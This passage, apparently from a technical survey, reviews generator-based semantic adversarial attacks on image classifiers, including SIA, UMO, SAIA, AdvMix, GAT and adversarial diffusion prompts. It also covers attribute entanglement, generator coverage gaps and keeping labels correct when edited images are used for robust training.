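AttGAN is also the generator in a related attack from the same group. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis*, start from real photographs, whereas ZOOM starts from generated faces. AttGAN's encoder compresses a photograph into a latent code, and its decoder redraws the face from that code and an attribute vector $a$ with 15 entries, including bangs, pale skin and smiling. Semantic Image Attack (SIA) changes the attributes and the pixels at the same time, using signed steps that raise the classifier's loss $L$:

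$$a \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon_a}\big(a + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_a L)\big), \qquad x \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon_x}\big(x + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

Each projection $\Pi$ keeps its input within a separate limit. In the main experiment, pixels could change by up to 1.5/255 and most attributes could take any value from 0 to 1. SIA allowed almost no change in the attribute that the classifier detects, so it could not fool an eyeglasses classifier by adding glasses. The search took 200 steps of 0.25/255, so pixels could reach their limit in six steps, while an attribute could cross at most a fifth of its range in all 200.

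After the last step, AttGAN redraws the face from the altered photograph and the altered attributes, so the pixel changes affect the final image only through the generator. Ordinary PGD with the same pixel limit fooled the eyeglasses classifier on 50% of images, but pixel changes passed through AttGAN fooled it on less than 2%. The table gives the success rates for four classifiers.

| What the attack changes | Eyeglasses | Goatee | Age | Sideburns |
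|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (AttGAN only redraws the face) | 0.02% | 3.49% | 0.15% | 3.32% |
| Pixels only | 1.83% | 13.58% | 6.10% | 12.51% |
| Attributes only | 32.67% | 83.59% | 90.90% | 67.97% |
| Both | 68.20% | 90.51% | 90.38% | 87.08% |

Changing attributes contributes more to the attack's success than changing pixels. Adding pixel changes helps greatly against the eyeglasses classifier, where the combined attack succeeds about twice as often as the two separate rates added together, but it doesn't help against the age classifier. When pixel changes do help, the failure is harder to interpret. Roughly half of the successes against the eyeglasses classifier seem to depend on a change that nobody can name.

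In return, the combined attack produces better-looking images. With larger steps of 4/255, attacks on attributes alone gave an SSIM of 0.80 after 200 steps, and the combined attack gave 0.89. Luo and colleagues suggest that when the pixels change too, the search doesn't need to exaggerate the attributes. They also report that SIA succeeds at least as often as PGD at the same pixel limit, with a success rate of 68% against 50% for eyeglasses at 1.5/255. The comparison favors SIA because it can also change the attributes, and at 4/255 both attacks succeed almost every time.

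SIA ranks attributes by how far the search moved them, not by how much the prediction changed. With signed steps, an attribute with a weak but steady influence can move as far as one with a strong influence, so ZOOM's ranking is easier to interpret. Still, SIA's results are plausible. A gender classifier responded most to lipstick and beards, and programs that locate points on a face responded most to mustaches and eyeglasses. As with ZOOM, a longer list made the attack stronger, and a version with 20 attributes succeeded more often and in fewer steps than the original with 15.

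### Searching without a list

Wang and colleagues removed the need for a user's list of attributes. Their system, UMO, starts with a random edit to StyleGAN's style vector and adjusts it until the same edit fools the classifier on many faces. Since a classifier may have several weaknesses, UMO keeps several edits. For each new face it updates only the edit that works best, so the edits gradually specialise. In one run with four edits, two changed the lighting or skin tone, one added smiles and one removed them. The researchers also repeat the search with a diffusion model, where a small network learns what to add to the middle layer of the denoising network.

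UMO completes its search without using any words. It then takes the difference between CLIP's vectors for the edited and original images and compares it with the text difference for each entry on a long list written by GPT-4, a language model. The closest entries become the diagnosis. A second score favours entries that differ from those already chosen, because otherwise a diagnosis that includes "lipstick" would also include "full lips", "lip gloss" and "bleeding lips".

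Wang and colleagues tested UMO on three classifiers with planted biases. It ranked smiling first for the gender classifier and lipstick first for the eyeglasses classifier. For the age classifier, it ranked brown hair above the planted bangs. Wang and colleagues argue that UMO discovered a real bias here, because 86% of the brown-haired faces in CelebA are labeled young. That figure means little without the share of young faces in CelebA as a whole. The results on a cat/dog classifier are more reassuring. UMO's StyleGAN and diffusion versions agreed on their top six attributes out of 88, and four of these, including green eyes and vertical pupils, also appeared in ZOOM's results.

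UMO can find failures that a fixed list of attributes might miss. Classifiers trained on ZOOM's images had almost no resistance to UMO's edits. But UMO can only describe a failure with words that GPT-4 supplied, so if the right word is missing, it reports the nearest one.

Later systems have language models propose attributes before the search. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) uses a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, to write a hierarchy of attributes, such as "beard" above "goatee". Its method, DiffEx, edits images with a diffusion model and needs no gradients. It scores the broad attributes by their effect on the classifier, keeps the highest-scoring few, and tries their subtypes, keeping only those that raise the score further. This takes much less computation than testing every combination, but it can miss attributes that cause failures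 only in combination.

DiffEx works on whole scenes, food and medical images as well as faces, but its score has no term for preserving the true label. For a retinal disease classifier, DiffEx found that one influential attribute was a macular hole, which is itself a retinal disease. Editing that attribute can change the image's true class, so DiffEx's images would need a separate label check before being used for training.

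Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, went further and let a language model run the investigation. Their agent, SAIA, proposes an attribute that a vision model may depend on, generates or edits images to test it, and draws a conclusion. To check the conclusion, it generates new images with and without the attribute. If the vision model's scores don't differ as predicted, SAIA revises the conclusion and starts again. It usually stops after two to four rounds. SAIA found that a CLIP model relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

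Li and colleagues also built 130 test models with known dependencies, and SAIA described these dependencies better than agents that did not check their conclusions. It had more difficulty with combinations. In ten additional models, each with two dependencies, SAIA found both in four of the five models that needed both attributes together, but in only one of the five where either attribute was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. It also did worse on unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds only to men in aprons. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's priors limit which attributes it tests. Automating the search therefore spares the user from listing attributes to test, but it can still miss some.

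### Entangled attributes

Even a perfect list of attributes fails if the edits do not match the attributes' names. Attributes are entangled when changing one also changes another. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) gives an example in which adding bangs to a man's face also added makeup and altered his identity. If a gender classifier changed its answer for that image, it would be wrong to attribute the change to the bangs. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) reports that other face editors changed a person's gender when asked only to remove a smile.

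Luo and colleagues checked ZOOM for this problem by editing one attribute at a time in 1,000 images and using CLIP to measure how much every attribute changed. The intended attribute usually changed most. But they had also used CLIP to choose the edit directions, so this test could easily miss cases where CLIP itself confuses attributes.

Newer generators have not removed the problem. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, tested six text-guided editors on about a million images. All six made unrequested changes, on average about 25 per 100 instructions. For example, a request for a bob cut often also produced straight or brown hair. Even Nano Banana, the best editor on CelebA, made about 14 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. The editors made more unrequested changes to men's faces, especially those of dark-skinned men,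 and to old faces. If a diagnosis finds differences between these groups, they could therefore come from the editor rather than the classifier.

Several partial remedies exist. One is to subtract the unwanted part of a direction. If $d$ is the direction for a facial expression and $g$ is a direction of length 1 for eyeglasses, the corrected direction is

$$d' = d - (d\cdot g)\,g$$

*Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that this kind of projection stopped glasses from appearing when the editor changed only an expression. The projection requires someone to know which unwanted attribute to subtract. Another remedy restricts an edit to a few channels, which UMO's size penalty also encourages. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) instead checks the finished image. It outlines the region where the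 edit belongs and requires a clear change inside and little change outside. This would catch an altered background, but not an edit to a haircut that also changes the hair's colour, because both changes fall in the same region.

Entanglement does more harm to diagnosis than to training. When an edit meant to add bangs also adds makeup, the image can still be a useful training example if its label is right, even though it is misleading evidence of why the classifier failed. Entanglement harms training when the unwanted change makes the label wrong, such as when glasses appear on a face labelled "no eyeglasses".

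### CLIP's own biases

ZOOM uses CLIP both to find the edit directions and to preserve the label, so CLIP's errors can affect both steps. CLIP is also fairly unreliable on faces. Nair and colleagues compared several models with human annotators on details such as hair colour, beards and hats. CLIP agreed with the annotators 35% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model that accepts images and text, agreed 80% of the time. ZOOM uses CLIP for an easier task, measuring whether an image has become more or less like a description, so the 35% probably understates how well CLIP does there.

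The social biases are harder to dismiss. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in a public dataset of 400 million captioned images and counted how often men and women appeared alongside particular terms. These counts predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the dataset. ZOOM uses an earlier CLIP with different training data, but the problem is not limited to one version. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) examined associations with race, gender and age in 131 CLIP models and traced them to the models' training data.

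Such a bias can hide the failure a developer wants to find. Suppose a gender classifier and CLIP both treat lipstick as strong evidence that someone is a woman. Adding lipstick to a man's face would flip the classifier's prediction, but CLIP would also register a change of gender. The attribute term would then penalise the edit, and the search would move away from it. ZOOM could therefore report low sensitivity to lipstick because CLIP has the same bias as the classifier.

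## Searching a generator's latent codes and prompts

UMO searches without a list of attributes by changing StyleGAN's style vector directly. Other methods also change a generator's inputs, such as the latent code of a GAN or the prompt of a diffusion model, and several train the classifier on the images they find. Most of the variation these inputs control has no name, so a developer usually has to look at the images to work out what went wrong.

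### Splitting the latent code

Gowal and colleagues stated the idea formally. Their method, AdvMix, assumes a generator $G$ whose latent code has two parts. One part, $z_\parallel$, determines the label $y$, and the other, $z_\perp$, has no bearing on it:

$$P(y \mid z_\parallel, z_\perp) = P(y \mid z_\parallel)$$

For handwritten digits, $z_\parallel$ might hold the shape and $z_\perp$ the colour. Any new value of $z_\perp$ then gives a picture with the same label. Semantic adversarial risk is the expected loss when an attacker chooses the worst value:

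$$\mathbb{E}_{(z_\parallel,\,y)}\left[\max_{\tilde z_\perp \in \mathcal{Z}_\perp} L\big(f_\theta(G(z_\parallel, \tilde z_\perp)),\, y\big)\right]$$

Training minimises this risk over the weights $\theta$, as in the min-max problem for pixel noise. A norm-bounded attack has to stay close to the original image, but this maximum covers $\mathcal{Z}_\perp$, the whole set of allowed styles, so a green 7 and a blue 7 are equally acceptable versions of a red 7.

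Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that such a clean split is rarely available, because nobody knows in advance every variation that affects a label. They approximate it with StyleGAN, using the coarse layers as $z_\parallel$ and the fine layers as $z_\perp$. Their published code represents a face as 18 layers of 512 numbers each, keeps the first eight layers fixed, and lets the search change the other ten. Since the fine layers mainly control colour, this split makes sense for a smile detector but would be wrong for a detector of blond hair.

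### How AdvMix searches

For each photograph, the published code works as follows.

1. Encode the photograph. Starting from StyleGAN's average code, take 2,000 gradient steps until the generated image matches the photograph, both in its pixels and in the internal responses of VGG-16, an image classifier. This happens once, before training.
2. Draw a random code, run it through StyleGAN's first stage, and use its fine layers as the new style.
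3. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the style, and move each number by 0.005 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: if a number is now more than 0.03 from its value in the random draw, bring it back to that limit. Take seven such steps.
5. Return to step 2 for a new draw. After five draws, keep the image with the highest loss.

Several codes can produce the same image, but with some of them the face changes too much when a new style replaces the fine layers. The encoding loss therefore also penalises a code if the face no longer resembles the photograph after this replacement.

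The random draw keeps the search among codes that the generator handles well. StyleGAN's first stage takes 512 random numbers, and nearly all such draws have a length close to $\sqrt{512}$, or about 22.6. The generator was trained on almost no codes of very different lengths, so it may turn them into nonsensical images. AdvMix avoids such codes by staying near a genuine draw, without computing gradients through the first stage.

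Much of the variation comes from these draws, since each one replaces the entire style, while the gradient steps explore only a small region around it. But the gradient steps matter too. In one test, 99.9% of the digits used to train the generator were red. If the generator copied that proportion, five draws would include a green or blue digit for only about one image in 200. AdvMix still prepared a classifier for those colours, so the gradient steps must have led the search to them.

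The search found that brighter skin and rosy cheeks made a smile detector more likely to classify unsmiling faces as smiling. Gowal and colleagues suspect that the detector had learned to associate smiles with flash photography, which a list of facial attributes would be unlikely to include.

### Attacking every layer of StyleGAN

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, let the search change coarse features as well. Their method, GAT, adjusts StyleGAN's style vector $s$, as ZOOM does, together with noise variables $n$, which add fine random detail. Starting from a generated image, GAT repeats the updates

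$$s \leftarrow s - \alpha_s\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(f(G(s,n)), c)\big), \qquad n \leftarrow n - \alpha_n\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_n L(f(G(s,n)), c)\big)$$

$c$ is the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability for the starting image. The minus signs make the updates raise that probability. Poursaeed and colleagues found this more effective than raising the loss on the classifier's original prediction. The search can also change the style or the noise alone. For a gender classifier, it took an average of 7.3 steps when changing the style and 6.2 when changing the noise.

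For training, GAT attacks small groups of neighbouring layers separately, such as layers 1 and 2, then 3 and 4. In a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, the top layers set the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers determine the furniture, and the bottom layers control colours and materials. Attacking them separately therefore produces different kinds of failure from the same bedroom. If GAT attacked all the layers together, the coarse changes would probably dominate, as they do when style and noise change together.

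GAT sets no limit on how much the image may change, but it discards any image that does not fool the classifier within ten steps. With a style step of 0.004, each style variable can move by at most 0.04, which is similar to AdvMix's limit of 0.03, although the two methods adjust slightly different variables. The larger difference is that GAT stays near the image's own style, while AdvMix starts from a random one.

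This difference is relevant to a dispute over whether to change the coarse layers. Gowal and colleagues leave them alone because they may affect the label. Poursaeed and colleagues reply that coarse changes do not alter a label such as gender. Each position is reasonable for its own method, because replacing all the coarse layers would produce a different face, whereas ten small steps usually produce a variation on the same one.

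Poursaeed and colleagues also object that encoding every photograph takes too much computation for large datasets. The published settings support this objection. AdvMix takes at most 700 search steps per photograph over 20 passes through the data, but encoding that photograph takes 2,000 steps, each of which runs the generator twice. GAT avoids this step by starting from generated images, though it can encode photographs if a user wants to edit them. In *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2021) instead trained a separate network to encode photographs in a single pass, then adjusted the generator to bring its reconstructions closer to the real images.

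GAT also works for tasks beyond classification. Poursaeed and colleagues applied it to a model that labels every pixel of a scene, using SPADE, a generator that draws the scene from a map of where each object belongs. The search changed the scene's appearance but not the map, which is also the correct answer.

### Searching for pairs of images

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, whose first version dates from 2017, search for two latent codes at once. The codes should produce nearly identical images that the classifier treats very differently:

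$$\max_{z,\,z'}\; L\big(f(G(z)),\, f(G(z'))\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert G(z)-G(z')\rVert_2 \le 2r+\varepsilon$$

The usual limit on pixel noise is $\varepsilon$, and $r$ is the largest distance expected between a photograph and the nearest image the generator can produce. Suppose a photograph is within $r$ of $G(z)$ and an attacked copy is within $r$ of $G(z')$. The photograph and its copy are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, so the two generated images are at most $2r+\varepsilon$ apart. Jalal and colleagues widen this limit to $2r+2\varepsilon$ for training, because an attacked photograph may be more than $r$ from every image the generator can produce.

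The search was developed to break Defense-GAN, a defence that replaces each input with the closest image a generator can produce and then classifies the replacement. A previous attack had reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on handwritten digits to 55%. A version of the new search, limited to images close to a given digit, reduced it to 3%.

To repair the classifier, training minimises a weighted sum of the worst disagreement between its predictions on paired images and its ordinary loss on real photographs. The disagreement term needs no labels because it compares the two predictions with each other.

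Jalal and colleagues tested this on a gender classifier for CelebA. Before adversarial training, 93% of the pairs produced by 10,000 iterations of the search were close enough to count, and the classifier gave different answers for the two images in 57% of those. After training, all the pairs from another 10,000 iterations were close enough, and the classifier still gave different answers in 22% of them. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 97%.

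The remaining 22% is less worrying than it sounds, because even a very good classifier would give the two images in some pairs different labels. Many of the images had features of both sexes, such as a trace of facial hair on an otherwise feminine face. Any classifier with two possible answers has to switch between them somewhere, and a pair can always lie on either side of that point. The size of the disagreement is more informative than its frequency. Jalal and colleagues measured it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, and the average fell from 2.47 to 0.08. Probabilities of 94% and 6% for the same class give a divergence of about 2.47, while 60% and 40% give about 0.08, so the trained classifier had become unsure about ambiguous faces.

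The argument that this should help with photographs has a gap. The distance calculation shows that a generated pair exists near every attacked photograph, but not that the classifier treats the photograph like its generated neighbour. It often treats them differently, and when Jalal and colleagues replaced CelebA photographs with their closest generated versions, the original classifier's accuracy fell from 97% to 84%.

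Jalal and colleagues report a large gain on handwritten digits. They started from a PGD-trained classifier, made one update on a batch of 50 generated pairs, then trained with PGD for five passes through the data, and repeated this cycle about ten times. Accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with an $\ell_2$ limit of 1.5 rose from 89.9% to 96.3%. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, reached 91.9%. A classifier seems unlikely to learn this much from about 500 generated pairs. They suggest that the pairs push it out of a local minimum, and that further PGD training then finds a better one. More pairs did not help, because the classifier began to overfit to the generator's flaws and could end up guessing at random.

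At a limit of 2.5, well beyond what it had trained on, the classifier still scored 95.2%. The drop of only one point could reflect real robustness, but it could also mean that PGD missed attacks that exist.

The method also has a narrower purpose than AdvMix or GAT. It uses a generator to improve norm-bounded training rather than to produce large edits. Its paired images must be almost identical pixel by pixel, so they cannot show the same face with different hair.

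### Adversarial prompts

Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, search the prompts of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. Words are awkward to optimise because no gradient leads from "snow" to "fog". But the model first converts each word into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and those numbers can change gradually. The search therefore invents a prompt of five or ten made-up words and adjusts their embeddings $w$ to raise the classifier's loss:

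$$\max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\big(f(G(x, y, w)),\, y\big)\right]$$

For each training photograph $x$, the generator keeps whatever determines the label $y$ and redraws the rest. When the task is to recognise birds or wild animals, a mask marks the animal, the diffusion model repaints everything outside the mask, and the original animal is pasted back in at the end. When the task is to estimate the distance to each part of a room, an add-on called ControlNet makes the generated room follow a given depth map.

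In this formula the maximum is outside the expectation, while in semantic adversarial risk it is inside. AdvMix can pick the worst style for each photograph, but an adversarial prompt has to work across many photographs. The prompt is therefore a weaker attack on any one image, but the method takes less compute overall because a single search can yield thousands of training images.

The search still takes a lot of computation, because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Yeo and colleagues cut the number of steps to five during the search, which also made it more stable, and usually used 15 to generate the final training images. In the depth experiments, one search took about 30 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, so the 32 searches for one of the models took about 16 hours of computing time, not counting the time to generate the 80,000 training images.

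An unrestricted search tends to find strange pictures. On Waterbirds, a dataset whose training photographs show waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, the prompts fooled the classifier with odd visual styles unlike the test photographs. Yeo and colleagues therefore added an optional term that uses CLIP to pull the prompt or its images towards a target, which can be a short description or about a hundred unlabelled photographs. When guided towards ordinary outdoor scenes, the search tended to put waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the combinations missing from the training data. These images were also more useful for training than those from the unguided search.

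Guidance and attack also strengthen each other. For the target "fog", prompting the model with that word alone gave a light mist, while the combined search gave thick fog. For wildlife camera photographs, an unguided search produced snowy backgrounds, while a guided search kept the grassland of the target site but camouflaged the animals in it.

### Newer attacks that could serve as the search

Several recent attacks change a diffusion model's internal codes instead of its prompt. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes a family that begins with DDIM inversion, which runs the denoising backwards to recover a noisy code from which the model can redraw a given photograph. The attack then changes this code to raise the classifier's loss. DiffAttack, one of this family, adds a term that preserves the picture's structure. Another, ACA, uses "skip gradients",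 according to *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025). These approximate the gradient without tracing it through every denoising step.

*ScoreAdv* (2025) avoids the long calculation in another way, by using the classifier's gradient to nudge the unfinished image towards a wrong class after each denoising step. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) point out in *NatADiff* that if the classifier is not already robust, this kind of guidance can produce an image almost identical to the one the model would have produced anyway, apart from a faint pattern that fools the classifier. Training on such images would mostly repeat norm-bounded training while using much more computation.

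Collins and colleagues use two remedies. They average the classifier's gradient over several transformed copies of the image, such as crops and rotations, which cancels much of the noise pattern. They also steer the diffusion model towards images that combine the true class with the wrong one, because real misclassified photographs often contain features of another class. The resulting images fool other classifiers more often and resemble real misclassified photographs more closely than images made with classifier guidance alone. But training on images that combine two classes is risky, because the original label may no longer be the only correct one.

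*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov et al., 2026) skips denoising and uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses a photograph into a smaller code and expands it again. The attack takes 150 gradient steps on that code and tests four resized or cropped copies of the image at each step. This method encodes real photographs quickly, and its changes are smooth rather than grainy. However, it penalises any pixel change larger than 16/255, which is twice the usual limit on CIFAR-10 but still far too small to replace a background. Counterfactual training would need a looser penalty and some other way to keep the label correct.

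### Comparing the searches

| Method | What the search changes | What limits it | Can it edit real photographs? | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvMix | Fine layers of StyleGAN's code | Within 0.03 of a randomly drawn style | Yes, after encoding | 2,000 steps once per photograph, then up to 35 per search |
| GAT | Style and noise variables, a few layers at a time | Ten steps, with no limit on pixels | Yes, with optional encoding | Usually 2 to 10 steps |
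| Robust Manifold Defense | Two latent codes | Pixel distance between the two images | No, both images are generated | 500 steps per batch on CelebA |
| Adversarial prompts | Embeddings of made-up words | A fixed object or depth map, and optionally a CLIP target | Yes, by redrawing the surroundings | About 30 minutes per prompt in the depth experiments |
| Latent Transfer Attack | The autoencoder's code | A penalty on pixel changes above 16/255 | Yes | 150 steps |

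GAT's search takes the least computation, but by default it trains on generated images, which need a source of labels. Of these methods, adversarial prompts are the best for changing the scenery around a real object, because they don't change the object's pixels. They don't help when the classifier's weakness involves the object itself, such as an unusual pose.

### What the generator cannot draw

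These searches can find only failures on images that their generators can produce. They therefore depend heavily on the premise that generators can produce the variation that matters, and GANs in particular have done poorly at this.

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured what several GANs leave out. A separate network labelled each pixel of 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images with one of 336 object classes, and the researchers compared the area that each class covered. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. A bedroom GAN left out people, cushions, lamps and several kinds of furniture. The generators produced scenes without the missing objects, rather than with blurred or distorted versions of them, so an observer who judged only the realism of the images would not notice the gap.

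A generator might be able to produce an object that rarely appears in its images. To check, Bau and colleagues tried to reconstruct real photographs using only the generator's later layers. These layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, so if they can't produce an object, neither can the generator. The reconstructions left out large human figures and the parallel lines of fences. The same method reconstructed the generator's own images almost perfectly, which suggests that a poor search for the best match didn't cause these omissions.

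These omissions affect AdvMix, and GAT when it edits real photographs, because both need to reconstruct a photograph before changing it. Suppose a photograph shows a person in front of a church. If the reconstruction drops the person, every edited version will lack one too. This might not harm a church classifier, but a classifier that detects people would train on empty scenes labelled "person". The search would also miss failures that occur only when someone is standing in the doorway. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) reports that a standard GAN struggled to reconstruct most of the real images in its training data, so the problem extends beyond a few difficult objects.

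Newer generators leave out less. Bau and colleagues combined the differences in object area between generated and real bedroom photographs into a single distance. It fell from 428 for an early GAN to 85 for a later one and 23 for StyleGAN, which still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. Text-to-image diffusion models learn from far larger and more varied collections, so they are less likely to omit a common object entirely. But Yeo and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion could not produce some of the image faults they wanted to train against, such as grainy noise. They attributed this to the guidance, because the word "noise" is ambiguous and the example photographs shared features other than the fault.

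A search can find images that the generator rarely produces, such as AdvMix's green and blue digits, but not images that it cannot produce. So if a search finds no failures, either the classifier is robust or the generator cannot produce the images that would fool it. Comparing the objects in generated and real images, as Bau and colleagues did, can help distinguish these cases, but it would not reveal a missing pose or kind of lighting.

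## Keeping the true label fixed, and choosing the training label

Without a limit on pixel changes, the easiest way to change a classifier's prediction may be to change what the image shows. If the training loop then attaches the old label, the classifier learns a mistake and can end up worse than before, whereas a search that finds nothing only wastes computation.

### An edit that removes the glasses

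Suppose an eyeglasses classifier gives a photograph of a woman in glasses a 95% probability of "eyeglasses", and the search can choose between two edits. Thickening her eyebrows lowers the probability to 40%, which is a failure because she is still wearing the glasses. Removing the glasses lowers it to 3%, which is correct for the new image. The table gives the loss if both edited images keep the label "eyeglasses".

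| Image | Probability of "eyeglasses" | Loss | Slope of the loss with respect to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Thicker eyebrows | 40% | 0.92 | −0.60 |
| Glasses removed | 3% | 3.51 | −0.97 |

The search selects the image with the highest loss, which is the face without eyeglasses. Training on that image then pushes the classifier's score about 19 times as strongly as training on the original photograph does, and in the wrong direction, towards "eyeglasses".

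Real photographs of bare faces, labeled correctly, counteract the wrong labels on the edited ones. If a quarter of the bare faces in training have the label "eyeglasses", and the classifier can't tell edited faces from real ones, the average loss is lowest when it gives each bare face a 25% probability of "eyeglasses". Its answers would still be right, but less confident. If more than half had the wrong label, it would answer "eyeglasses" for bare faces.

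Repeating the search does not correct the error. Training on the thicker eyebrows removes that failure, so the search finds another. But the loss on the bare face stays high as long as the classifier's prediction is correct, so the search keeps finding the same edit.

### Relying on the latent code or a second model

AdvMix gives a photograph a new style and keeps the old label, assuming that the style doesn't affect it. No later step checks whether the label is still correct. If the style does affect the label, the errors will be systematic. For example, a search against a blond-hair detector can turn hair brown and keep the label "blond". Gowal and colleagues tested AdvMix on four CelebA labels but named only "smiling", because they considered the other three sensitive, so readers can't judge whether a change of colour makes those three labels wrong. Accuracy on photographs improved for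 all four, which suggests that wrong labels were not very common.

ZOOM uses CLIP to check the label and penalises an edit that changes CLIP's prediction. The penalty is one term in a weighted sum, so a large enough gain in the other terms can outweigh it. Even a strict check would let through some wrong labels, because the search collects images on which the classifier's prediction differs from the old label and CLIP's does not. The classifier is wrong on some of these images, and CLIP is wrong on others.

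Suppose 10% of edits change the true label and the judge misses a tenth of those, which is 1% of all edits. The classifier predicts the new label each time, so all of these look like failures. If the classifier also gets 5% of the harmless edits wrong, real failures make up another 4.5% of all edits, and 18% of the images collected have the wrong label. If training then reduces the classifier's error rate on harmless edits to 0.5%, 69% of the images collected have the wrong label, even though the judge is no worse than before. The same arithmetic applies to any safeguard that misses a fixed share of label changes.

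Song and colleagues had used a similar check, a classifier built into their generator. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained on images from that method, accuracy on ordinary test images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on three datasets. They attribute the drop partly to poor image quality, which they think gets worse when a search requires two classifiers to disagree.

### Stopping early

GAT keeps an image only if it fools the classifier within ten steps. Poursaeed and colleagues introduced this rule to exclude unrealistic images, but it should also help keep the label correct, since a short search usually makes a small change. However, a search can change the prediction quickly and still change the picture a lot. For example, a good eyeglasses classifier responds strongly as the frames fade, so an edit could easily remove them within ten steps and make the label wrong. GAT's style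 edits do sometimes remove objects from a scene or insert new ones.

The rule also produces fewer images as training makes the classifier more robust. Fooling the classifier then takes more steps, so more searches reach the limit without producing an image.

### Masks, depth maps and the extra elephant

Yeo and colleagues protect the label more directly, by pasting the original animal back into the repainted scene. This guarantees that the giraffe stays in the image, provided the mask covers all of it, but the search can still add other animals. In their experiments on wildlife camera photographs, it sometimes painted an elephant beside the giraffe. Photographs labelled "background", which contain no animal, were especially vulnerable, because there was nothing for the mask to protect and any new animal made the label false.

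The guidance was part of the cause. To steer the search towards a new camera site, they averaged CLIP's vectors for 64 photographs taken there. Many of these photographs probably contained animals, so the average represented animals as well as the site. The loss also contributed, because it favoured images with a low probability of "giraffe", and a clearly visible elephant lowers that probability very effectively.

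Their solution was to search for uncertainty instead of error. With seven classes, the new search minimises

$$-\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7} \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the classifier's probability for class $k$. The lowest possible value is 1.95, when all seven probabilities are equal. If an inserted elephant leads to a prediction of 94% "elephant" and 1% for each other class, the value is 3.96, so the search now avoids it. Under the old objective, the same elephant would have been an excellent find. The new objective still permits animals outside the seven classes, and perhaps also crowded scenes that leave the classifier undecided.

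In depth estimation, too, the generated room can stop matching its label, because a prompt may make ControlNet ignore the depth map rather than fool the depth model. Yeo and colleagues tried two remedies. The first stops the search when the loss reaches a threshold. For one model, the threshold was 0.08, a little over three times that model's usual error on unaltered images. The second starts the denoising from a noisy copy of the original photograph, which preserves the layout but limits how different the room can look. The version of ControlNet that follows segmentation maps, which mark what each part of a scene contains, was too inaccurate to be useful.

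Adversarial searches can't use a common safeguard, which is to discard bad images by checking a trained classifier's confidence. ALIA, an earlier method that generates training images from prompts written by a language model, filters its images this way. An adversarial search chooses images because they fool that classifier, so the filter would discard valid images that the classifier gets wrong along with the bad ones.

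### What people saw in the images

In the larger of two human checks on these methods, Poursaeed and colleagues showed crowd workers 4,800 adversarial images of ten kinds of scene, plus cars and cats, and had them choose labels from a list. Three workers judged each image, and the majority vote matched the true label for 99.2% of images. The figure was 99.7% when the search had changed only StyleGAN's noise variables and 98.7% when it had changed the style. The vote did not match the true label for about 30 of the 2,400 style images, a few of which were unrecognisable.

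This check is good evidence for scenes, but bedrooms and churches are easy to tell apart. It included no faces, even though their dispute with Gowal and colleagues over coarse edits is about labels such as gender.

The study by Luo and colleagues did include faces, but it was much smaller. Its 34 participants each answered ten questions about whether an edited image and its original had the same true label. They said the labels matched in 91% to 94% of answers about faces and 88% to 90% of answers about cats and dogs. In a separate test of realism, participants picked out the edited animals only 51% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 62% to 72% for faces. The edited animals were therefore more convincing than the edited faces, but people doubted their labels more often.

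The two studies' results are closer than they look, because one counts majority votes and the other counts single answers. If three people each independently agree with the label 95% of the time, their majority agrees 99.3% of the time. Neither study reports the share of wrong labels late in training, when few real failures remain and the safeguards matter most.

### Which label to train on

Even a perfect edit needs a training label. AdvMix starts from a labelled photograph, so it can use the photograph's label. ZOOM starts from a generated face that nobody has labelled, so it uses the classifier's own prediction for the unedited face $x$ as the label for the edited face $\hat{x}$:

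$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(\hat{x}),\, f_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

ZOOM rewards the classifier for keeping the same prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. Suppose the classifier fails to detect a pair of rimless glasses, but detects them once the hair colour is changed. ZOOM treats the correct second prediction as a failure and trains the classifier to predict "no glasses" again.

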